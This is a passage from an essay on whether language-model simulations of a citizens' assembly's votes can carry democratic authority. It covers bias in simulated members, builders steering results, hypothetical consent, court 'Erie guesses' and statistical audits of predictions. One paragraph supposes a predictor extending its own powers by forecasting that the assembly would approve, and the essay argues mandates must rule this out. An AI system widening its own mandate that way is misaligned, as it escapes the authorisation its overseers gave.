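In the last row, the rating has almost reached zero, while the test score has fallen by only two points. A city that checked the characters' life stories and the model's general test scores would probably notice nothing wrong.

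All these models are old, and larger ones may stay in character better. But in Jang and colleagues' 2026 simulations, agents changed sides almost as often when they could not see the other agents' remarks as when they could, which is what a bias in the model itself would produce.

### Steering, unnoticed influence and shared error

One version of the charge that one author writes all the voices is that the builder arranges the verdict they want. Taubenfeld and colleagues' retraining shows that this is possible, but a builder doesn't need to retrain anything. Suppose each of the six choices has two defensible options, which makes 64 possible systems. If 58 of them predict "industry first" and six predict "households first", a builder who prefers the second result can install one of those six systems and truthfully describe every setting. These experiments show that rigging a predictor this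 way would be easy, but not that anyone has done it.

An honest builder can also influence the result without noticing. An engineer might adjust the prompt until the simulated members sound realistic, and one who grew up in a refinery family may stop at a different version from one who grew up in a district that often loses its water. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that adjusting prompts and models to make simulated and human behaviour interchangeable gives no formal statistical guarantee. Cummins's results support this form of the charge most strongly, since reasonable setups gave very different answers and nothing in the output showed which was right.

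Errors can also come from the model that all the simulated people share, even if the builder has chosen every setting carefully. In a study published by Harvard's Ash Center, researchers asked simulated Americans about US intervention in the war in Ukraine. The simulated liberals mostly opposed it and compared it to the Iraq war, while the simulated conservatives supported it. The model's training data ended in September 2021, and real opinion after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 was the opposite. Adding more simulated liberals would not have corrected the error, because they would have relied on the same training data.

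Newer training data would fix that particular mistake, but other shared errors are harder to trace to a cause. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions are more consistent with one another than real philosophers' answers are. A hundred simulated members who are overly consistent in the same way resemble the work of one author, even though nobody designed them to be that consistent.

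### Human procedures have organisers too

A defender of prediction can reply that somebody also sets the agenda of a citizens' assembly, invites the experts and trains the facilitators. A facilitator who lets one confident member talk for ten minutes may change the result, and nobody will know by how much, because a city cannot hold the same assembly again with a different facilitator. But a city can publish its predictor's code and prompts, and a critic can then rerun the night of the pump failure with one setting changed. Cummins's 66 alternatives to the Argyle study show how useful such reruns are.

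The builder can easily lose this advantage. Rerunning a simulation requires the same model, and companies keep changing theirs. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) cite earlier research in which simulated opinions changed significantly as the model was updated. Members may also object to the city publishing their profiles, which could contain their politics and life stories. In a real assembly, a member who thinks the chair is unfair can complain, ask for another expert or vote against the motion out of irritation. A simulated member complains only if the model generates a complaint, which depends partly on the builder's prompt.

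Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, suggests another defence by distinguishing measurements from forecasts. A measurement has to correspond to something that exists, such as a population's present opinions. A forecaster only has to predict an outcome, and can use a model to do so without talking to anybody. On this view, it doesn't matter if one engineer invented all 100 members, as long as the predictions come true. But most of the drought system's decisions would never come to a real vote, so the engineer's choices could go uncorrected for years.

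### Rival builders, many settings or the group's own choice

The city could hire several teams to build predictors separately from the same records. It could let the refineries choose one team and a residents' association another. A rigged prediction would then stand out from the others, and if the predictions agreed, one engineer's taste would be unlikely to explain the result. Agreement is weaker evidence that the teams haven't all made the same error, because they might use the same language model or models with similar training. Jang and colleagues' six models came from four companies, and all six predicted the wrong side in the South Korean reactor poll. Somebody also has to choose the teams, write their instructions and decide what the valves should do when the predictions disagree.

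Another remedy is to run every reasonable setup and publish all the results, arranged from lowest to highest in a chart called a specification curve. Cummins recommends this, and advises researchers to state in advance what they want to predict and how they will judge success. If 58 of the 64 drought systems predict "industry first", the builder's choices probably matter little, but if only 34 do, they matter a great deal. These proportions are not probabilities, because a builder could shift them by adding 40 slightly reworded copies of a favourite prompt.

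Someone also has to decide which setups are reasonable. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) notes that a specification curve made by hand reflects one analyst's idea of a sound method, and uses AI agents to produce a wider range of analyses. The agents used an international survey to study immigration and support for welfare. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already in a country leaned strongly towards a negative conclusion, while those based on the number of new arrivals leaned towards a positive one. An analyst who considered only one measure would have published a misleadingly stable curve. AI agents make such omissions less likely, but someone still has to choose and instruct the agents.

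Even with every result published, the city still has to choose a setup. Cummins chose the best one on half of the human data and tested it on the other half. For the 85 people, the chosen setup's error rose from 0.003 in the first half to 0.38 in the second, so its success had been mostly luck. For the 500 respondents in the Argyle data, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The drought assembly has 100 members, which is closer to the small sample, so a setup chosen because it best fitted the assembly's past votes could easily predict new ones poorly.

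The assembly could instead choose the settings itself, much as the food charity's participants decided how much voting power each group should have. Members could vote on what the profiles contain, how long the simulated discussion lasts and which counting rule to use. They should vote before seeing what each setting predicts, or they will in effect be voting on the outcome. This gives them control over choices that an engineer would otherwise make, but somebody else would still have written and explained the options. Voting on the settings also can't remove an error that all the available models share.

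Doing this thoroughly can take years. Farrell and Han describe the dispute over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, drawing on David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to include patients and donors' families, who saw the problem differently. They took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept.

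More modestly, the members of an assembly could each spend an afternoon writing their own profile, checking the votes the model predicts for them in a few practice emergencies, and correcting the ones it gets wrong. The builder would then have much less to invent about the members, but would still choose the practice emergencies.

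## Whether an accurate prediction has the group's authority

Suppose the drought system were never wrong about how the assembly would vote, and it predicted that "industry first" would win by 52 to 48. After a real vote, most people think the losers have a reason to go along with the decision simply because the group made it. A decision that gives people such a reason has authority over them. A correct prediction may not give the 48 members that reason when nobody has voted.

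The idea that computers might make voting unnecessary is old. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) cites Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. In a 1962 essay for the CIA, *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, Orrin Clotworthy reasoned that every vote must have a cause, whether rational, emotional or accidental. After Nate Silver successfully forecast an American election, the blog post *do we want to be able to predict an election result* asked what the point of voting would be if predictions were 99.999 per cent accurate.

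Suppose a city's predictor has forecast every mayoral election for decades, down to the last vote. It now forecasts that Rivera will beat Stone by 51,000 votes to 49,000, so the council cancels the election, saves the cost of the polling stations and swears Rivera in. Everyone accepts that Rivera would have won, but both candidates' supporters can still object that nobody elected Rivera.

Skipping a vote because the result is certain can be acceptable. Texas, for example, lets a city cancel an election when no candidate has an opponent. But there the result is certain because other people could have stood and chose not to, and an existing law sets out when the city may skip the vote. Stone did stand, and the council decided by itself that a vote would be pointless.

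A perfect predictor could leave Stone worse off than an unreliable one. Revel and Pénigaud warn that anyone who could claim to embody exactly what the people want could silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. After an ordinary election, Stone can argue that voters have changed their minds and campaign for another chance. With a perfect predictor, the mayor could answer every complaint by citing that night's figures.

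### A hypothetical vote and a real one

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why anyone should follow principles just because they would have agreed to them in the situation Rawls imagined. He wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A real contract, by contrast, is in itself a reason to keep its terms, even for someone who misjudged the deal when signing it.

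In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other has the winning cards and refuses. Perhaps the second player would have agreed to abandon such hands if asked beforehand. That hypothetical agreement only draws attention to how fair the proposal is. Refusing now breaks no promise, and if the player could show that the proposal was unfair, there would be no other objection to answer.

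In the same way, if 52 members would have voted for "industry first", that may suggest that the plan is sensible. But a refinery worker among the other 48 who can show that the plan is unfair doesn't also have to argue against the authority of a vote, because the group never held one.

If the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, a court could not fairly force a sale at $100 on Wednesday. Even a perfect prediction of what the assembly wanted in spring would be open to the same objection if its members learned in July that the refineries were wasting water.

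Dworkin allowed that hypothetical consent sometimes counts. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, the fact that he would have agreed to a transfusion helps to justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns it. He lost nothing by not being asked, because his will at the time already favoured the treatment. An accurate prediction of how the assembly would vote tonight, on tonight's facts, is more like the transfusion case than the painting case. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to predictions about a past or idealized assembly than to predictions about the present one.

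But the doctor has one patient, while 48 of the assembly's 100 members would have said no. In a real vote, those 48 would be bound by a procedure in which they had an equal say. Without the vote, they have neither agreed to the plan nor had a say in it. At most, they would have agreed to put it to a vote.

A prediction can still help to justify an action. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) describes the social-contract tradition as justifying things by appeal to rational agreement. An operator who followed an accurate prediction at 2 a.m. has a better defence than one who tossed a coin, but that defence doesn't oblige the 48 to accept the outcome.

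### What people lose when the result is the same

How much the missing vote matters depends on why people value voting. The entry *Democracy* in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics distinguishes instrumental value, which lies in a procedure's results, from non-instrumental value. Non-instrumental value comes either from the fairness of majority rule or from the relationships that taking part makes possible.

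If only results matter, a perfect predictor is as good as the assembly and uses far fewer resources, but there is also no special reason to predict the assembly. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm for writing perfectly just laws. Someone who cared only about results would prefer this algorithm to a perfect prediction of what the legislature would pass. Lovett and Zuehl see strong reasons to adopt it, but think that people would lose something by no longer governing themselves.

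Philosophers disagree about what that loss would be. On Lovett and Zuehl's reading, Kolodny values democracy for preventing a social hierarchy. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), Kolodny denies that democracy is justified by giving people what they want or making them self-governing. A predictor that nobody controlled would create no social hierarchy, because everyone would be equally powerless. But real predictors have owners, and whoever can edit the drought system has a power over other residents that those residents don't have in return.

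For Lovett and Zuehl, democracy also makes citizens joint authors of what their state does. Their shared intentions have to bring about the outcome, so it isn't enough for the outcome to match what they want. If a couple decide to paint their house blue and do it together, they are joint authors of its colour. If a stranger correctly guesses their taste and paints the house blue while they are out, they get the same result but are not its joint authors. The 52 sleeping members are in a similar position, since they have no shared plan for the valves.

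Taking part in a decision can also change the participants. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s. He thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them for teaching citizens to take responsibility. If a perfect predictor replaced juries, defendants would receive the same verdicts, but citizens would lose that practice. The loss would be small if a group skipped a few votes on valve settings, but large if an assembly stopped meeting.

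A predictor could forecast how discussion would change members' minds without the discussion taking place. Suppose 45 of 100 members support "industry first" now and 58 would support it after a day's discussion. If the system acts on the second figure, 55 members will face a decision they don't support, without having heard the arguments that would have persuaded some of them.

Finally, nobody has to answer for a predicted vote. Leike admitted that simulated mini-publics have this weakness. Revel and Pénigaud add that a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice, but has no responsibility for it.

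### The case for keeping language models out

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge language models against six democratic values. These are equality, authorisation of those who hold power, participation, conciliation between opposing interests, the transformation of people's preferences through contact with others, and collective intelligence. Their case against using the models in formal decisions runs roughly like this:

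1. Democracy has to let people with conflicting interests and values live together, so the losers need a reason to accept defeat.
2. Procedures for this purpose have to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote meets these conditions if a constitution protects basic rights and persistent minorities.
3. Language models don't meet them, and arguably never will. Nobody can inspect how a model reached its answer, a second run may give a different one, and people with a stake in the result have a reason to manipulate it.
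4. Citizens have to do some valuable things for themselves, such as taking part in politics and changing their minds by engaging with opponents.
5. Formal democratic decisions should therefore not depend on language models.

Lazar and Manuali set inaccuracy aside and ask what would be wrong with AI representatives that worked well. The fourth premise applies fully to a perfect predictor. Whether the third applies depends on how the predictor works. If a virtual democracy publishes each member's weights and predicted vote, anyone can recount the votes, but nobody can do this if a language model outputs only the winner. Perfect accuracy wouldn't solve this problem, because the losers would still need a way of knowing that the model was never wrong.

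They also doubt that AI representatives would preserve collective intelligence, because real political conflict brings out hidden information and new proposals. A perfect predictor would reproduce the result of that conflict in each case. But over the years, people who no longer argued about water might have fewer ideas about it, and the predictor would then be accurately predicting the decisions of a less thoughtful group.

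Lazar and Manuali are less worried when the stakes are low. They see little harm in using these methods to involve the public in designing chatbots, and they think AI representatives are at least worth testing. They are also much more open to using language models outside formal decisions. The models could moderate online discussions, choose what people see in their feeds, translate or simplify official information, and answer conspiracy theories with tailored arguments. They could help citizens on online forums discover what others believe, provided nobody treats the output as settling a dispute. With better tests, they could also summarise responses to public consultations. However, Lazar and Manuali did not think the models available when they wrote were reliable enough for these roles.

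They mainly compare language models with votes and other human procedures. When the pump fails, nobody can hold a vote, and the alternatives to a model are a preset default or an official's guess. Neither gives the assembly's members a say that night, but if they had approved one of them in advance, they would at least have had a say in how the city would decide.

### Authorising a predictor

Groups often let somebody else decide for them. Corpus Christi's council authorised the city manager's office to start the emergency surcharges, and a household that dislikes the timing still has to pay. The drought assembly's charter, which sets the conditions for a prediction, could also authorise software to act on it. Suppose members adopt such a charter in May by 70 to 30. Its mandate covers failures that leave less than an hour to act, and it lasts until the end of September.

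The decision in August then gets its authority from the vote in May. The system's accuracy only shows that it is following its mandate, as a treasurer's receipts show that the money went where the members wanted. If the system makes a wrong prediction despite proper care, its decision still has the assembly's authority, as an official's honest mistake would, although the city may owe someone compensation. If an engineer installs the same system without asking anyone, its decisions have no authority, even if all its predictions are accurate.

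The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point about doctors in *Making Truth Safe for Democracy*, where he says their right to perform procedures on people comes mainly from consent, not expertise. A predictor that is never wrong is an expert on the assembly's opinions, which is an excellent reason to appoint it, but someone still has to appoint it before it has the assembly's authority.

An unauthorised predictor might have some authority from another source. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* mentions coordination, alongside consent and expertise, as a basis for a state's authority. In an emergency, even the 48 have a reason not to reopen valves by hand, because one plan for the whole network keeps the pressure up better than dozens of private ones. But they would have the same reason if the operator had chosen the plan at random, so it doesn't depend on the prediction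 being accurate.

Revel and Pénigaud's point about responsibility suggests the objection that a council can question an official, and dismiss one who abuses a power, but can't hold software to account. A council can't hold a written rule to account either, and Corpus Christi's drought rules still bind its customers. But councillors can read a rule and work out much of what it will require before they pass it. Members who authorise a predictor accept results they can't foresee, and afterwards they have nobody to question. The mandate can solve the second problem by naming an official who must answer for the system's decisions and for leaving it switched on.

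### Scope, revocation and people who never agreed

The May vote covers only failures that leave less than an hour to act. It doesn't settle who should go short if the repair takes three weeks. A perfect predictor might correctly forecast that the assembly would let it decide that too. If it could act on this forecast, it could keep extending its own powers, and its authority would again rest on votes that nobody held. The mandate therefore has to rule out extensions based on predictions. Acting on a forecast that members would withdraw the mandate is less dangerous, and a cautious assembly could tell the system to respond to such a forecast by switching to a preset default.

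Members also have to be able to withdraw the mandate in practice. Revel and Pénigaud argue that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation. If people came to see an AI as superintelligent, they would no longer feel qualified to resist its judgment, and the authorisation would become unconditional. A perfect record could encourage that attitude, even though this system predicts only what the members themselves think. An expiry date helps because the mandate then ends unless members renew it. The city also needs staff who can still run the valves without the system.

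The 30 members who opposed the mandate lost an ordinary vote, so it binds them if majority decisions bind them at all. But they lost more than most minorities do, because the mandate also removes their chance to speak, bargain or persuade someone in every later dispute it covers. The assembly could reasonably require a larger majority for such a mandate, or let a fixed number of members reserve certain questions for a real vote.

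Most residents had no vote in May, because the lottery chose only 100 of them. The assembly gets its power over the others from the law that created it, and it can't give the predictor more power than it has itself. For example, it couldn't authorise the predictor to cut off a neighbouring town outside its jurisdiction. Future members never agreed to the mandate either, and if it had no end date, it would eventually govern an assembly in which nobody had voted for it. Lovett and Zuehl discuss the same complaint about old constitutions, which critics call government by the "dead hand of the past".

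*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimated how abstainers would have voted in 363 scenarios, including national elections and participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In the study, AI representation was more effective for abstainers than for arbitrary voters. Average turnout worldwide was 61 per cent in 2024, so such estimates could give a fuller picture of what an electorate wants.

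Counting them as votes raises a separate problem. The same study lists low trust in democratic processes among the reasons people abstain. Someone who stays home out of distrust hasn't authorised anyone to vote for her, and an accurate prediction of her behaviour on election day would be that she doesn't vote.

### How much power the group really holds

A vote to authorise a predictor may still leave most of the power with whoever runs it. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process.

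| Level | Role of the democratic process |
|---|---|
| L0 | None, because the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the organisation asks for it |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under preset rules |
| L3 | Makes binding decisions |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under preset conditions |
| L5 | Also controls when and how the group uses democratic processes |

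The same predictor could be at opposite ends of this scale in two cities. If a water utility installs it without consulting anyone, the arrangement is at L0, even if the valve settings closely match what residents want. If the assembly controls when the predictor runs, what it may decide and when a real vote must replace it, the arrangement is close to L5. The predicted votes don't raise the level, because Ovadya and colleagues require a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage of the decision, and a predicted vote has no participants.

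They also warn that moving to a higher level can be risky if the process leaves people uninformed or represents them badly. A mandate would be much less convincing if members had heard only from the company selling the predictor before they voted.

### Deciding for a patient who cannot speak

Medicine has long relied on such predictions. When a patient can't make a decision and has left no instructions, a relative or other surrogate may have to choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate prefers something else. This standard is called substituted judgment. The pump failure is similar in that the people entitled to decide can't do so in time and waiting would cause harm.

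In medicine, too, a surrogate's authority comes from the patient's appointment or from the law, which may give the role to a spouse or an adult child. A neighbour wouldn't gain the right to decide by predicting the patient's wishes more accurately than the family could.

The patient usually bears the main burden of a medical decision, whereas a majority of the assembly can put the burden on a minority. A surrogate also tries to follow one person's values, while the assembly's 100 members have conflicting values and may not settle on a common view until they meet.

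Above all, the assembly can still decide for itself. Substituted judgment applies only while a patient is unable to decide. A surgeon who knew for certain that a conscious, competent patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask. The assembly's members resemble an unconscious patient only for the few minutes before the pressure falls. The city can reach them by phone by breakfast, and it could call an emergency meeting instead of waiting seven weeks.

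When an unconscious patient is likely to wake soon, doctors give the treatment that can't wait and leave other choices to the patient. If the drought system followed the same principle, it would set the valves for the night, and the members would decide who gets less water during the three weeks of repairs.

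## Checking predictions and returning decisions to the group

A system that returns some decisions to a group needs a rule for when to ask the group and a way to find out how often it was wrong when it didn't ask. US federal courts have faced both problems since 1938 because they regularly have to predict how another court would rule.

Many lawsuits between people from different states go to federal court even though state law governs them. Before 1938, federal judges could decide these cases on their own view of the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2020) describes how a Kentucky taxi company took advantage of this. The company wanted to enforce a monopoly on picking up passengers at a railway station, which Kentucky's highest court considered illegal, so it dissolved itself, reincorporated in Tennessee and won in federal court. In *Erie Railroad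 v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court ended this practice by requiring federal judges to apply the state's law, including the law its judges had made.

That is easy when the state's highest court has recently ruled on the point. If it has never ruled on it, or last did so many decades ago, the federal judge must predict how it would rule today, which lawyers call an "Erie guess". Glassman points out in *Making State Law in Federal Court* that the 1938 decision did not require judges to predict anything, and argues that they should use their own judgment about the best result. But prediction became the usual practice. In a 1967 ruling, the Supreme Court described a federal court in this position as "in effect, sitting as a state court".

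### How the guesses turned out

Clerkin (2021), in *Predicated Predictions*, searched for every case in which a federal court had predicted that a state's highest court would abandon one of its own earlier decisions. Shaull randomly sampled 100 predictions of all kinds from federal courts covering seven states, from Arkansas to North Dakota.

| Study | Predictions | Later confirmed | Later rejected | No answer |
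|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerkin | 97 | 46 | 21 | 30 |
| Shaull | 100 | 23 | 5 | 72 |

Among the predictions that received an answer, state authorities confirmed 69 per cent of Clerkin's and 82 per cent of Shaull's. The success rates for all predictions may differ, because a state court can answer only when somebody brings it a suitable case. The answers Clerkin found took eight years on average.

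The law can change for other reasons in that time. In 1973, a federal judge predicted that Ohio's highest court would stop denying compensation to careless victims in certain railway-crossing cases. The court did so ten years later, but only after the legislature had changed the rule for negligence cases generally. Clerkin therefore calls predictions "verified" or "rejected" instead of correct or incorrect.

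A wrong guess can also stay in effect after the group has corrected it. Federal courts face this problem when they predict how a state's highest court would rule, and Costa, a federal appeals judge, began an opinion on it with the words "Erie guesses are just that—guesses." In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled against a woman trying to recover a stolen painting because it predicted that New York's highest court would require owners to search diligently for their property. The New York court rejected that requirement in 1991, but the federal court refused to reopen her case, reasoning that lawsuits have to end at some point.

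### Reasoning like the group or counting its members

In *Prediction and the Rule of Law* (1995), the law professor Michael Dorf objected to judges predicting a higher court's decision by adding up the likely votes of individual justices. The core of his argument, given in the Dorf on Law blog post *Raich, Pregerson & Prediction* (2007), is that this method treats the higher court as "the sum total of the views of the individual judges", when impartial judges are supposed to keep their own views apart from what the law requires. Even if the count is accurate, the parties therefore get a ruling based on the justices' opinions instead of the law.

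According to Dorf on Law's *Child porn, 6th Amendment and Anticipatory Overrulings* (2008), a lower court may conclude that the law has changed by reasoning as the higher court might, but it shouldn't do so by counting how many of that court's judges would vote each way.

In one of Clerkin's cases, from 1976, a federal judge in Iowa looked at what particular justices had written about a statute, noticed that they now formed a majority, and predicted that the state's highest court would not apply it. An appeals court disagreed. Four years later the Iowa court struck the statute down, going further than the judge had predicted. Dorf could accept that counting the justices' views produced a good forecast and still say that it was the wrong way to decide a lawsuit.

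Virtual democracy is designed to add up members' predicted votes, which is fine for most of the drought assembly's decisions. When members decide whether jobs matter more than household water, they may vote as they please, and the result is meant to be the sum of their views. Dorf's objection applies when the assembly interprets a rule it has already made. Suppose it has resolved that essential services lose water last, and 55 members dislike the company that runs the chlorine plant. Virtual democracy might predict that these members would deny that the plant is an essential service. The company could fairly object that the assembly owed it an interpretation of the resolution, not a forecast of the members' dislike.

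A city could therefore use predicted votes to answer questions about priorities, and rely on the wording and purpose of past resolutions to answer questions about interpretation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *(When) Should Lower Courts Try to Predict Supreme Court Rulings?* suggests another way to combine prediction and interpretation. Judges would reach their own view of the law, use prediction mainly to avoid rulings that a higher court would probably reverse, and rely on legal principle where the forecast is least clear.

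### Sending the question back

A federal court can also put the question to the state's highest court, a procedure called certification. When Shaull wrote, every state except North Carolina had some version of it. But seven of the ten largest states did not take questions from federal trial courts, and a state court can decline to answer.

Sometimes a federal court has to ask a state's highest court what state law is instead of predicting the answer. SCOTUSblog's *Mckesson v. Doe* reports on a case about whether a police officer could sue the leader of a protest. The U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that an appeals court should have certified the question to the state's highest court before entering such an uncertain area of state law. One reason it gave was that the dispute raised new issues that particularly called for the judgment of state courts.

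Federal judges' practice of guessing how a state's highest court would rule is still in dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, asked the Supreme Court to review two rulings that had imposed legal duties on Uber based on such guesses (*WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts’ “Erie Guessing”*, 2025). It wanted federal judges to follow what the state court has declared rather than guess.

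Shaull lists what some federal courts consider before they certify a question: how unsettled the law is, how well they know it, how busy both courts are, how often the question will come up again, and how much the delay would hurt the parties. Most of these factors concern the chance of a mistake or the burden of avoiding one.

### A rule for when to ask

The drought assembly could turn the same considerations into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the predicted verdict is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong one, *C* the cost of asking the members and *D* the cost of waiting for their answer. The system should ask when:

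*p* × *L* > *C* + *D*

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an error that would cost $1 million. A special meeting costs $30,000 and the delay another $50,000. The expected cost of acting on the prediction is $100,000, which is more than the $80,000 cost of asking the group, so the system should ask. The two costs would be equal at an error rate of 8 per cent. On the night of the pump failure, a delay of a few hours might cost several million dollars, so the system should act even if its prediction is little better than a guess.

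The rule assumes that somebody knows *p*. In this example, a builder who believes the error rate is 6 per cent will act, and one who believes it is 12 per cent will ask. The model's stated confidence is a poor guide, since Jang and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were badly wrong.

It also assumes that the group gives the right answer when asked. If a rushed meeting with a thin briefing would catch only three-quarters of the errors, asking the group would save $75,000 on average, which is less than the $80,000 it costs.

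The rule treats each decision separately, which can hide a large total loss. Suppose the system makes 1,000 small decisions a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of a $5,000 error. The expected loss is only $500 per decision, too little to justify spending $80,000 to ask the group, but it adds up to $500,000 over the year. If most of the errors come from one misunderstanding, such as a wrong assumption about whether members count car washes as industry, a single question could prevent most of that loss.

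Adding up dollars also ignores who loses them. A loss of $1 million to a refinery counts the same as a loss of $1,000 to each of a thousand households. And the formula places no value on members deciding for themselves, so an assembly that cares about this should ask its members more often than the formula indicates.

### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate *p* is to audit the predictions by putting a random sample of the predicted decisions to the real group and comparing the results. If 300 random checks find no errors, the city can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct predictions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. As a rule of thumb, *n* checks without an error put the rate below about 3/*n*. Three errors in 300 checks would raise the limit to about 2.6 per cent.

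An assembly that settles twenty questions a year would need fifteen years to complete three hundred checks, even if it did nothing else. Even at ten minutes a case, the checks would take 50 hours of meetings. If the assembly makes only twenty checks and finds no errors, it can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 14 per cent.

The city could phone a few random members each week and ask how they would vote on a recent case. That is cheaper, but it tests predictions of individual votes, not of the verdict.

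Random selection is essential. The court studies don't have a random sample, because the questions that reach a state's highest court are the ones somebody thought worth fighting over. An assembly that reviewed only the decisions residents complained about would have the same problem. It would probably see a higher error rate than the rate across all decisions, and it would miss any errors in decisions nobody complained about.

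A purely random sample can miss the decisions that matter most. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a year and 100 of them are serious, a sample of 300 will contain about three serious ones. The city should sample serious decisions at a much higher rate, or check them all, and report their error rate separately. It should also start a new audit whenever the builder changes the model, since 300 successes by last year's version are weak evidence of how well this year's will do.

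The builder shouldn't choose the sample or grade the answers. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. They also doubt that ordinary accuracy tests can validate simulations of policies, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that was never tried. An audit avoids part of this difficulty because auditors can still ask the assembly which valves it would have chosen, even though they can't observe how the city would have fared if the other valves had closed.

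### Correcting an average

A small audit can also improve an estimate based on thousands of predictions. Suppose a city wants to know how much support the system's actions have on average. It could average the predicted approval for every decision, which is precise but perhaps biased. Or it could average the real approval in the audited cases alone, which is unbiased but imprecise. *Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), combines the two:

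corrected average = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*X*ᵢ) − *Y*ᵢ]

Here *f* is the predicted approval for a decision and *Y* is the real approval. The first sum covers the *N* decisions nobody has checked (*X̃*), and the second covers the *n* decisions the group has checked (*X*). The second term is the predictions' average error, which the formula subtracts.

Suppose the average predicted approval is 80 per cent. In the audited cases, the model predicted 79 per cent on average, but the members' real approval was 70 per cent. The predictions were 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 9 = 71 per cent. Overestimates are common when a system picks the plan with the highest predicted approval. The correction accounts for this bias only if the audit samples the plans the system carried out, not its discarded drafts.

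The 95 per cent confidence interval is the corrected average plus or minus 1.96 × √(*s*²/*n* + *t*²/*N*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and *t* is the standard deviation of the predictions. With *n* = 100 audited decisions, *N* = 10,000 others, *s* = 15 points and *t* = 20 points, the estimate is 71 per cent, plus or minus 3 points. If real approval has a standard deviation of 25 points, the audited decisions alone would give 70 per cent, plus or minus 4.9 points.

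The gain depends on the quality of the predictions. If *s* were 30 points, the margin would be 5.9, wider than it would be without the model. *PPI++* (2023) presents an improved method that adapts to this quality, so that poor predictions don't make the estimate worse.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the model works, but their basic method requires that the audited and unaudited decisions come from the same distribution and that the model has not learned from the audited cases. A builder who retrains the model on the audited cases therefore needs fresh cases to test the new version.

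The method corrects the average error but can't settle an individual decision. Suppose the system predicts 55 per cent approval for closing one valve. Subtracting 9 points gives 46 per cent, which suggests that the members would reject the closure. But if the errors vary by 15 points around their average, there is about a 39 per cent chance that a majority would approve. The city has learned that its system is less popular than it looked, but it would have to ask the members about this valve.

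### Leaving the checking to each person

Habermolt relies on users to check the agents that represent them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of that person's views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges the memory sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed statements and may add one of its own. The platform picks a winner using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever someone joins or changes something. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

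Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each discussion were, using a score that approaches 1 as two texts become more similar. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied, at 0.747.

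This suggests that the agents partly fall back on a language model's usual answer when the memory doesn't cover the topic. The comparison isn't conclusive, because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people who ask for an interview may have more distinctive views. But longer memories didn't help, so a city may still need to interview members about the particular question, even if it already has a lot of information about each of them.

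Users can edit or withdraw anything their agents have written. Each week the platform emails them the recent action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote or may never have looked at it. The weekly check compares an action with the agent's memory of the user, so it can't detect a mistake in that memory.

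A correction usually updates the agent's memory but leaves its earlier opinions in similar discussions unchanged. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement. Separate buttons for the two would solve this. To find out how many errors go unnoticed, the platform would have to ask a random sample of users whether specific opinions were theirs.

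Luo and colleagues want people to have a say before the simulation runs, and they set three conditions for using one in policy. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. The people simulated should help design and test the model and interpret the results. An identifiable person should be accountable for every important choice, and those affected should have a formal way to challenge it.

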